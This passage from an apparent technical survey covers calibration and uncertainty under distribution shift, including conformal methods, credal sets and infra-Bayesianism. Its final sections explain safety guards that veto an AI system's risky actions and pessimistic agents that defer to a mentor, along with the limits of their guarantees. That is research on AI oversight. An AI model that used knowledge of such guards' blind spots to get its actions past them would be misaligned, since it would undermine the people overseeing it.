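Here errₜ is 1 if the interval at step t missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval. With a target of α = 0.1, a starting value of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the share of misses over 10,000 predictions is guaranteed to be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%. This holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary.

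The method requires the true answer soon after each prediction. A company that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand has the answer the next day, but for a system facing one irreversible decision, the answer comes too late.

Even with quick feedback, the method can meet its target with useless intervals. Suppose conditions change so much that every new error exceeds all 99 calibration errors, and the engineer does not update the calibration set. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009. After ten misses, αₜ is 0.01 and the interval uses the largest calibration error. An eleventh miss lowers αₜ to 0.001, which makes the next interval unbounded. Each unbounded interval counts as a success and raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine of them return αₜ to 0.01, and the next interval misses. From then on, nine intervals in ten are unbounded and the tenth is wrong, which gives exactly 90% coverage. Adding the new errors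 to the calibration set would break this cycle, but only after the system had made many mistakes.

### Limiting the loss by the size of the shift

Another approach is to let coverage fall and calculate the largest possible drop. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another, coverage can fall by at most this distance. When 20% of deployed cases are novel and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.2, so a system with a 90% target keeps at least 70% coverage. Coverage in the earlier example was 72%, close to this minimum.

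In 2023 Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a more general bound, for calibration cases that may each come from different conditions. The engineer gives case i a weight wᵢ, chosen without looking at the data, and

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,  where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ)

The term dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if case i and the new case swapped places. For independent cases, it is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two cases.

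Suppose 49 of the 99 calibration cases are recent and come from the same distribution as the new case, while the other 50 are older and come from a distribution at distance 0.3. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the bound guarantees 60% coverage. If each old case gets a weight of 0.1, the old cases' total share falls to 5/55. The coverage loss is then at most 0.055, and the bound guarantees 84.5% coverage.

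The bound suits gradual change, where an engineer can reasonably trust recent cases more than old ones. But calculating it requires knowing how far the new conditions are from the old. For a completely novel input, that distance is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### A guarantee without correct answers

The methods above all need calibration cases with known answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) removes this requirement for language models by using agreement between two answers in place of correctness. The researchers have the model answer each calibration question twice and record whether the answers match. They then fit a rising step function that converts any confidence score into an estimated rate of agreement. After calibration, the model answers each question only once.

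The average gap between the stated confidence and the true rate of agreement is guaranteed to shrink at least about as fast as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of calibration questions, whatever distribution the questions come from. This rate is slow, since halving the bound takes about 64 times as many questions. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

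Zollo and colleagues found that the method also substantially improved calibration for correctness across five tasks and nine models. They state that this improvement depends on how closely agreement follows correctness. As with ensembles, agreement cannot reveal a mistake that every answer shares.

### Assuming that slopes stay within their past range

None of these methods gives a finite interval with guaranteed coverage where there are no data. That requires an assumption about how the answer behaves there, and Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, propose one that users can state openly. They assume that outside the data a function never rises or falls more steeply than it does somewhere inside. For a single input variable, if the slopes seen in the data range from a to b, then for a new input x above a training input x₀,

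f(x₀) + a(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + b(x − x₀)

Every training input gives such a pair of limits, and the method keeps the tightest ones.

Suppose a city has records of its electricity demand for temperatures from 20 to 35 degrees. Over that range, average demand rose by between 1 and 3 units per degree, reaching 60 units at 35 degrees. If it keeps rising at a rate within those limits, average demand at 39 degrees will be between 60 + 4 × 1 = 64 and 60 + 4 × 3 = 72. Pfister and Bühlmann proved that the midpoint, 68, is the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error. If demand had always risen by exactly 2 units per degree, the same assumption would give exactly 68.

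The gap between the limits also measures how risky an extrapolation is, and Pfister and Bühlmann turn it into a score by dividing it by the standard deviation of the noise. If the standard deviation is 2 units, the score at 39 degrees is 8/2 = 4, so not knowing the function matters more than the noise. Unlike distance from the data, the score does not rise when an input changes without affecting the answer, such as a record wind when demand does not depend on wind. In simulations where the assumption held and half of the test points lay outside the data, ranking points by distance identified only the half inside as safe, while the score identified about 75% of all points before errors rose.

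The assumption can be wrong. In the second section, a ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 predicted 111 at x = 20, where the true value is 400. The slopes of x² in the training range run from −6 to 6, so under the assumption the value at x = 20 must lie between −93 and 111. The network's prediction equals the upper limit, and the true value is far above it. Applying the same assumption to the curvature instead of the slope gives exactly 400, because the curvature of x² is constant. We cannot tell from the data which version to use. Pfister and Bühlmann compare their assumption to a Bayesian prior that gives no weight to functions with steeper slopes and takes its limits from the data.

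They build prediction intervals from the limits on quantiles. An 80% interval, for example, runs from the lower limit on the 10% quantile to the upper limit on the 90% quantile. They tested this by predicting the foliage mass of trees from crown area, and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its measurements. They divided each dataset into eight parts, first at random and then by size. In the second test, each model had to make predictions for a range of sizes missing from its training data.

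Standard intervals covered about 80% of cases in the random splits but fewer in some of the splits by size. The intervals that fell short included those adjusted by conformal prediction, whose guarantee does not apply to splits by size. The intervals based on slope limits kept their coverage in both kinds of split, though they were somewhat wider than necessary outside the data. This is good evidence for the assumption on these two datasets, where quantities change steadily with size, but Pfister and Bühlmann say that nobody can check the assumption for new inputs.

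### Learning from noise in the input

Shen and Meinshausen found that noisy data can reveal something about a function beyond the range of the inputs. Most regression models add noise to the answer, Y = g(X) + η. Their method, engression, assumes that the noise acts on the input first:

Y = g(X + η)

Suppose g squares its input, the largest training input is 2, and the noise added to the input lies between −1 and 1. At X = 2, the outcomes range from 1² = 1 to 3² = 9, so the highest ones show what g does near 3, beyond the training inputs. If the noise were added to the output instead, the outcomes at X = 2 would be 4 plus noise and contain no information about g(3).

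A model that learns only the average outcome at each input throws this information away, so engression learns the whole distribution. A network g takes the input and a random number ε and produces a sample outcome. Training minimises

E|Y − g(X,ε)| − ½ E|g(X,ε) − g(X,ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent random numbers. The first term rewards samples close to the real outcomes, and the second rewards spread among the samples. Together they form a proper score.

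Shen and Meinshausen proved that with unlimited data the method recovers g up to the largest training input plus the largest noise value, which is 3 in the example. More noise therefore allows extrapolation over a longer distance. The result holds if g is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing near the edge of the data and the noise is symmetric. The upper end of a prediction interval is correct over a shorter range than the median. If the noise is uniform, the median is correct up to X = 3, but the 95% quantile only up to X = 2.1, because its value at X depends on g(X + 0.9).

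Engression's assumption is false if the noise acts on the answer. Shen and Meinshausen proved that, in this case, engression fits approximately a straight line through the data when a quadratic function is observed at two input values. The line is wrong, but its error is more predictable than that of the arbitrary curves ordinary regression allows.

The researchers tested the method on 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. They predicted one variable from the other, always training on the smaller or larger values and testing on the rest, which gave 590 combinations of data and split. They chose the settings for engression and the two ordinary networks by cross-validation. The table gives the share of combinations in which each method's squared error on the test data exceeded the best method's by more than the stated amount.

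| Method | Over 10% worse | Over 30% worse | Over 100% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Network trained on absolute error | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Network trained on squared error | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 62% | 28% |

The researchers predicted nearly every pair in both directions, and engression did well even though the noise assumption cannot hold fully in both unless the relation is a straight line. Linear regression often came second, possibly because many of the relations were nearly straight outside the training range. Some of engression's advantage may therefore come from its tendency to fall back on a straight line, which would help less where a relation bends sharply.

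Shen and Meinshausen also compared 95% prediction intervals on three datasets. Most methods' intervals covered about 95% of the training data, but only engression's kept good coverage outside the training range. In one dataset, the relation between global mean temperature and radiation was curved in the training range and straight beyond it, so the linear methods fitted the wrong line and their intervals missed much of the test data. Engression's intervals do not account for error from limited training data, so they could be too narrow when the sample is small.

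## Possibilities the model leaves out, and sets of probabilities

The methods described so far spread probability over a fixed collection of answers or rules. Anything outside the collection has probability zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero, so no amount of data can raise it. A designer can try to reserve some probability for whatever is missing, or replace the single distribution with a set of distributions.

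### Outcomes nobody has seen

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, including 40 species seen exactly once, and wants to estimate the probability that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this kind of problem while breaking Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes their estimate as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Here that is 40/1,000, or 4%.

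This works because a record picked at random from the list can stand in for the next bird. Its species is new to the other 999 records exactly when it appears only once in the list, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 records. This gives the chance of a new species after 999 birds instead of 1,000, but the difference is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) confirms that the estimate's bias falls in proportion to 1/n. Geneticists face the same problem when they decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the estimate to bound how often language models make things up, which a later section explains.

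The Good–Turing estimate requires no assumption about how common each species is, but it is accurate only in absolute terms, not in proportion to the true chance. If the true chance of something new is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.01 percentage points, but it is useless to someone for whom the new thing would be a disaster. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that Good–Turing fails the stricter test of relative accuracy when each species, ranked from most to least common, is a fixed fraction as common as the one before it.

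A Bayesian can build novelty into the prior instead. Under a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows for unlimited new kinds, the next of a series of observations is new with probability

α / (n + α)

where n is the number of observations so far and the designer chooses α. With α = 41.6, the prior expects about 40 species to appear once among 1,000 birds, and it gives a new species a probability of 4.0%, in agreement with Good–Turing. But once the designer has fixed α, the formula depends only on n. If all 1,000 birds had belonged to different species, it would still give 4%, while Good–Turing would give 100%.

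Neither formula works when the source changes, because both treat the next observation as exchangeable with the earlier ones. If the birdwatcher flies from Kent to Brazil, almost every bird will be new, but both formulas will still give 4%. The formulas can also fail with a single source if each observation depends on the one before. *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that researchers had shown Good–Turing to work for such sequences only under restrictive conditions.

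### Hypotheses nobody has listed

An unseen bird still belongs to a known category, but a scientist may lack the right theory altogether. To allow for this, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* defines it as the complement of all the hypotheses seriously proposed at a given time, which amounts to the claim that all of them are false.

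The difficulty is that Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else" does not predict anything in particular. Suppose a doctor gives two diseases, A and B, a prior of 0.45 each and leaves 0.10 for the catch-all. A test result has probability 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B. If its probability under the catch-all is c, then

p(A | result) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0045 + 0.10c)

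This is 0.67 if c = 0, 0.27 if c = 0.2 and 0.08 if c = 1. To calculate c, the doctor would have to average over diseases that nobody has thought of. The doctor therefore cannot say how likely A or B is, but can still compare them, because the odds of A against B are 2 to 1 whatever c is.

*G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces an argument on this point between the statisticians Dennis Lindley and George Barnard. Lindley was content to give the other hypotheses some prior ε and work conditionally on the rest. Barnard replied that this lost the normalisation, and with it any basis for comparing posteriors from different experiments.

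Philosophers have also asked how probabilities should change when someone thinks of the missing theory. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and leave the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. Economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had proposed a similar principle, often known as Reverse Bayesianism.

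However, keeping the ratios fixed can give contradictory advice. Suppose an engineer knows of one way a sensor can fail and one way its software can fail, and gives each a probability of 0.5. She then discovers a second software fault and gives it 0.2. If the two known faults keep their ratio, each falls to 0.4. But "the software failed" now has probability 0.6 and "the sensor failed" has 0.4, so the ratio between these two has changed, although they were also equally likely before. A seminar abstract from Stockholm University rejects the general principle and defends a narrower one. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, doubts that any plausible restriction will work, and thinks we have to consider people's attitudes towards possibilities they are not yet aware of.

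### When every hypothesis is false

Without a catch-all, a Bayesian can become certain of something false. The following example is adapted from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). A coin is fair, but the only hypotheses under consideration are a 20% and an 80% chance of heads, with equal prior weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After h heads and t tails, the odds are

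4^(h − t)

Suppose a coin is fair, but a model considers only two equally likely hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.8 or that it is 0.2. Before the first toss, the model's average probability of heads is 0.5, which is correct. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds favor the 0.8 hypothesis by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the average rises to 0.8. A fair coin produces a result at least this uneven, in either direction, 37% of the time.

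More data can make the false certainty stronger. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 100 about 32% of the time, and the odds are then at least 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. In the earlier example with hypotheses of 30% and 60%, the posterior eventually favored the one closer to the truth. Here both are equally wrong, so chance determines which one it favors. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that the posterior can alternate between equally good approximations forever. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that a wrong model generally does harm however large the sample, whereas the influence of an ordinary prior fades as data accumulate.

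*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example in which no hypothesis is ever a good approximation. The sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. A Bayesian who assumes independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and starts by considering every bias equally likely, predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). After the first seven tosses this probability is 6/9 = 0.67, but the next eight tosses are all tails. After those eight, the probability has fallen to 6/17 = 0.35, but the next sixteen tosses are all heads.

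*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same problem in prominent cases from macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model even though other measures did not show large differences in fit. The usual remedy is to compare the model's predictions with the data and change the model if they disagree. This would soon show that both coin hypotheses are wrong, but on a novel input there are no data to compare with.

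### Replacing one distribution with a set

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* considers how likely it is that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. It suggests 0.75, but our evidence does not seem precise enough to favour that over 0.75001 or 0.7497. An alternative to a single distribution is a credal set, K, which contains every distribution that the evidence leaves open. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in K gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If one designer puts 0.2 on the shape rule for buses, another puts 0.7, and nothing favours either, then the probability that a white vehicle shaped like a bus is a bus has a lower value of 0.2 and an upper value of 0.7.

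A set of distributions doesn't give each action a single expected reward, so an agent also needs a rule for choosing. Maximin picks the action whose worst expected reward is best:

a* = argmax_a min_{P∈K} E_P[r(a)]

Under the earlier scoring rule (+1 if right, −4 if wrong, 0 for abstaining), the worst expected score is 0.2 − 3.2 = −3 for answering "bus" and 0.3 − 2.8 = −2.5 for answering "lorry", so the classifier abstains. Credal sets are closed and convex by definition, so they include their boundaries and every mixture of their members. This does not affect maximin choices, because a mixture's expected reward is never lower than that of its worst component.

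The best-known argument for credal sets comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) works through a version with two urns. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Each ticket is for one urn and one colour, and pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Most people value the red and black tickets for urn II equally, but less than those for urn I.

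No single probability can explain this. If red has probability q in urn II, the two tickets are worth 100q and 100(1 − q), which add up to $100, so they can't both be worth less than $50. With a credal set in which q runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the red ticket's worst expected value is 100 × 0.4 = $40 and the black ticket's is 100 × (1 − 0.6) = $40. Urn I has only one possible distribution, so its tickets are worth $50 each.

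Choosing at random can also improve the expected payoff that maximin guarantees, whereas it never raises an ordinary Bayesian's expected payoff above that of the best single option. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two urn II tickets expects 0.5 × 100q + 0.5 × 100(1 − q) = $50, whatever q is.

A precise Bayesian can reply that one distribution already distinguishes ignorance from a known chance, because data affect the two differently. If every composition of urn II is equally likely, drawing a red ball and putting it back raises the probability of red from 1/2 to about 2/3, whereas for urn I it stays at 1/2. On this view, people who pay extra to avoid urn II are making a mistake that we should not build into a theory of rational choice.

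The precise Bayesian can also argue that this caution can forgo a sure profit. Suppose a dealer offers the red ticket for urn II at $45 and then the black one at $45. A maximin agent who considers each offer separately values each ticket at $40 and refuses both, although buying both would guarantee a profit of $10. A precise Bayesian would always buy at least one. A maximin agent who knows about both offers in advance can secure the profit by planning to buy both, but critics object that whether the agent buys the black ticket then depends on whether it bought the red one, even though the urn has not changed.

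### Dilation, inertia and scoring

New evidence can make a credal set wider, an effect called dilation. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and you have almost no idea whether a certain theorem is true, so its probability p runs from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows both facts tells you that either the coin landed heads and the theorem is true, or it landed tails and the theorem is false. Then

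P(heads | message) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p

Your probability of heads was exactly 0.5 and now runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The opposite message would have widened it by the same amount, so you could have known in advance that hearing the message would make you less certain about the coin. A defender of credal sets can answer that the message tied the coin to something you know little about. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion count as rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not a special defect of credal sets.

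Inertia is the opposite problem, in which evidence has no effect. If the set includes every Beta(a,b) prior over the coin's unknown bias, then after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, each prior predicts heads with probability (a + 900)/(a + b + 1,000). Because a and b can be as large as we like, the predictions still cover every value between 0 and 1. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, raises this objection against people who adopted credal sets to respect the evidence.

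Evidence can narrow the set's predictions if the set excludes priors that barely respond to evidence. If a + b must equal 2, the predictions initially range from 0 to 1, but after the same tosses they range only from 0.898 to 0.900. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. But someone has to choose the number 2, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* reports the complaint that such restrictions bring back assumptions the evidence does not support. For novel inputs such as the white bus, some inertia is appropriate.

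Credal sets are also hard to score, and the problem resembles the one that Bengs and colleagues found for reported distributions over probabilities. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and who wants the best worst-case Brier score, would report 0.5. That report has an expected score of 0.5 for every probability in the range, and any other report has a higher (worse) expected score for some of them. A forecaster with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 would also report 0.5, as would one who was certain that the chance was 0.5.

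*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes several responses to the lack of an exact counterpart to proper scores for imprecise forecasts. The philosopher Jason Konek regards this lack as part of what it means to be imprecise, and has developed scores that weigh the best case against the worst. Fröhlich and Williamson found that good scores and good calibration, which go together for precise forecasts, do not always go together for imprecise ones. A precise Bayesian will see this as a serious practical drawback, because developers train and compare models by their scores.

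### Infra-Bayesianism

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2020) presents a theory of learning built on credal sets. Standard guarantees for Bayesian learners require realizability, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. An agent in the real world cannot meet this condition, because the world contains the agent and is far more complex than anything the agent can compute.

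In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" corresponds to the set of all distributions over sequences in which every other bit is 0, and it assigns no probabilities to the remaining bits. The agent can have an ordinary prior over several such hypotheses, but within each one it assumes the worst-case distribution.

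Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of "yes". Omega, an excellent predictor, picks one to ask, and a correct answer wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can pick a question the Bayesian will get wrong, unless the Bayesian would get both right, which has a probability of 1/4. The true expectation is therefore 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475. An infra-Bayesian assigns no fixed probabilities to Omega's choice, considers the worst case and refuses to bet. A Bayesian could also avoid the loss by giving some prior weight to a hostile Omega, but would have to think of that possibility first.

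Updating a set needs more care than updating one distribution. If an agent simply applies Bayes' rule to each member, it can abandon a plan that it correctly judged best at the start. Kosoy and Appel therefore store each member as a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor and b is a number. When the agent observes an event L, the update is

(m, b) → (m·L, b + m((1 − L)g))

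The first part keeps only the histories in which L occurred. The second part adds the expected reward g from the histories that L ruled out. A final step rescales the whole set.

The example uses a fair coin and two possible environments. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent plans to say "tails" when it sees tails, which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The coin then lands heads.

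| Agent says | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it would have planned before the toss. Without the stored 0.5 and 0.25, both answers would have a worst case of 0 and the agent would be indifferent between them. If the set contains only one distribution, the stored number is the same for every action, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

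The main theoretical results concern regret, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn. Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent's reward with the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the right credal sets from the start. Kosoy studied bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees the outcome. In one example, the agent sets a city's traffic lights. The average total number of leisure trips is constant, but nobody can predict how drivers will divide them between the beach and the cinema. Kosoy proved that regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

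Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to tasks with many steps. For one standard class of these tasks, they reduced the growth of regret over T episodes from roughly T^(2/3) to √T, though their algorithm is too slow for practical use. They also partially answered the charge of excessive caution. If several hypotheses in the class are true, an agent with low regret gets at least about as much reward as the most favourable of them guarantees. But at least one hypothesis must be true of the environment, even if it describes very little, and useful hypotheses about the real world might still need too much detail to write down.

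In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on small problems. In one, an agent chooses between two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7. In a risky world, the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent assigns the probability shown in the table.

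| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds it kept choosing the worse arm, and its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. A less extreme prior would also have avoided the disaster. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so if the world is risky with probability x, the better arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10x, which is below the other arm's 0.3 whenever x is more than 4%. The experiment therefore supports taking catastrophes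 seriously more than giving up precise probabilities. The next section describes another option, putting an upper bound on the probability of harm.

### Credal neural networks

A neural network can output a credal set directly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes two designs that give each class a lower and an upper probability. The credal deep ensemble trains its networks to output both numbers, while Cre-INN uses networks that calculate with intervals throughout. The amount of computation required has held such methods back. According to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), one Bayesian version has proved robust but takes about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) aims to produce credal sets with less computation. It compares methods by training time and by how well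 they detect novel images with a network trained on CIFAR-10.

To detect novel images, researchers have to turn each set into a single score. A common choice is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. For a yes-or-no question, if the probability of "yes" ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits. A range of 0.4 to 0.9 scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, but so does the much wider range of 0.1 to 0.9. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses this score, acknowledges that other researchers have criticised it, and tests alternatives.

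The same work responds to the argument of Li and colleagues that uncertainty about labels is not evidence of novelty. Its credal sets widen when an input's features differ from those of the training data, which ties their width to novelty. But they would stay narrow for a novel input whose features overlap with familiar ones, as with the dogs that one network could not tell from cats.

Detection scores also do not show whether a set contains the right probabilities. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* measures how often the set includes the true distribution over labels (coverage) and how small the sets are. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the set from several training sets, for example from different hospitals, and derives limits on a model's error when the data come from a distribution in the set. The distribution of data from a new hospital unlike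 all the others could fall outside the set, and the limits would then not apply.

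## Acting cautiously when the extrapolation is uncertain

An agent that uses a credal set prepares for the worst distribution in it, but somebody has to decide which distributions to include. A set that is too small can leave out the true distribution, while in one that is too large, every action will do badly under some distribution, and the agent will do nothing. One solution is to start from a Bayesian prior and keep every theory that the data have not made too improbable.

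Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out where the cut-off should be. They study a guard, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm exceeds a limit. Suppose ten theories fit the data equally well. Nine give an action no chance of causing harm, and the tenth gives it a 90% chance. The average is 9%, so a guard with a limit of 10% would allow the action, even though it will probably do harm if the tenth theory is true. A guard that used the highest estimate would block it. But with a long enough list of theories, that guard would block everything, so its designers need a reason to exclude the least plausible ones.

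### How far the true theory can fall

Let πₜ be the posterior weight of the true theory after t observations. Let p(z) be the probability that this theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability over all the theories, counted by their weights. Bayes' rule gives πₜ₊₁ = πₜ p(z)/m(z). Now take the inverse and average it over the observations that the true theory can produce:

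E[1/πₜ₊₁] = (1/πₜ) Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = (1/πₜ) Σ m(z) ≤ 1/πₜ

The p(z) cancel and the m(z) sum to at most 1, so the inverse posterior of the truth never rises on average. Statisticians call such a quantity a supermartingale, or a martingale if its average stays constant.

Suppose a coin is fair, but under a rival theory with equal weight it lands heads 80% of the time. The inverse posterior of the true theory starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.6 and tails lowers it to 1.4, so the average is still 2.

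Jean Ville's 1939 inequality turns this into a guarantee. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. If the quantity were a price and the chance were higher, an investor could make money on average by buying at the start and selling when the price had multiplied by k. Setting k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

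If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the inverse of its posterior starts at 100 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.0005. The guard therefore uses the highest harm estimate among all theories with a posterior of at least 0.0005. With at least 95% probability, the true theory is always among them, so the guard never underestimates the risk of any action. Unlike conformal prediction, this guarantee doesn't depend on new cases resembling old ones, but the true theory must describe any change in conditions.

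The table shows how the cut-off for δ = 0.05 depends on the prior.

| Prior on the true theory | Cut-off | Most theories that can reach it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 200,000 |

If a theory with a weight of 0.001 predicts disaster, a guard using the first cut-off ignores it, while guards using the other two block the action. Nobody knows how much prior weight the true theory has, so the designer has to guess, and a guess that is too high invalidates the guarantee.

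Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a simulated gambling machine with ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward. There were 1,024 possible lists, each treated as a theory with equal prior weight. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a certain level. When the guard's cut-off was close to zero, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At moderate cut-offs, it performed much like a guard that averaged the theories. A 95% guarantee would need a cut-off below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

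Even a guard given the true theory allowed frequent explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. The limit on each action therefore has to be much stricter than the overall risk the designer would accept.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent itself, whereas a guard can only veto actions that another system proposes. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

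An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, can act in its place. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It hands over control if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of handing over control tends to zero.

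Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, imagine a doomsday model that agrees with the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The two models have made the same predictions so far, so the data cannot separate them, and the doomsday model keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is high enough to include the doomsday model, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or calls the mentor. If w is the prior weight of the true model, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

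(1 − β) / (c × w)

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, keeping this below 5% requires β = 99.995%. If the doomsday model has only a thousandth of the true model's weight, β has to be 99.99995%. The designer does not need to describe the event in advance, or even recognise it. But the theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid an unprecedented cure.

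A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one action always gives twice as much reward as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, at every level of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in realistic settings, because people often miss patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen. Their argument for this is informal, and nobody can run the full agent to check it.

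### Counting each "I don't know"

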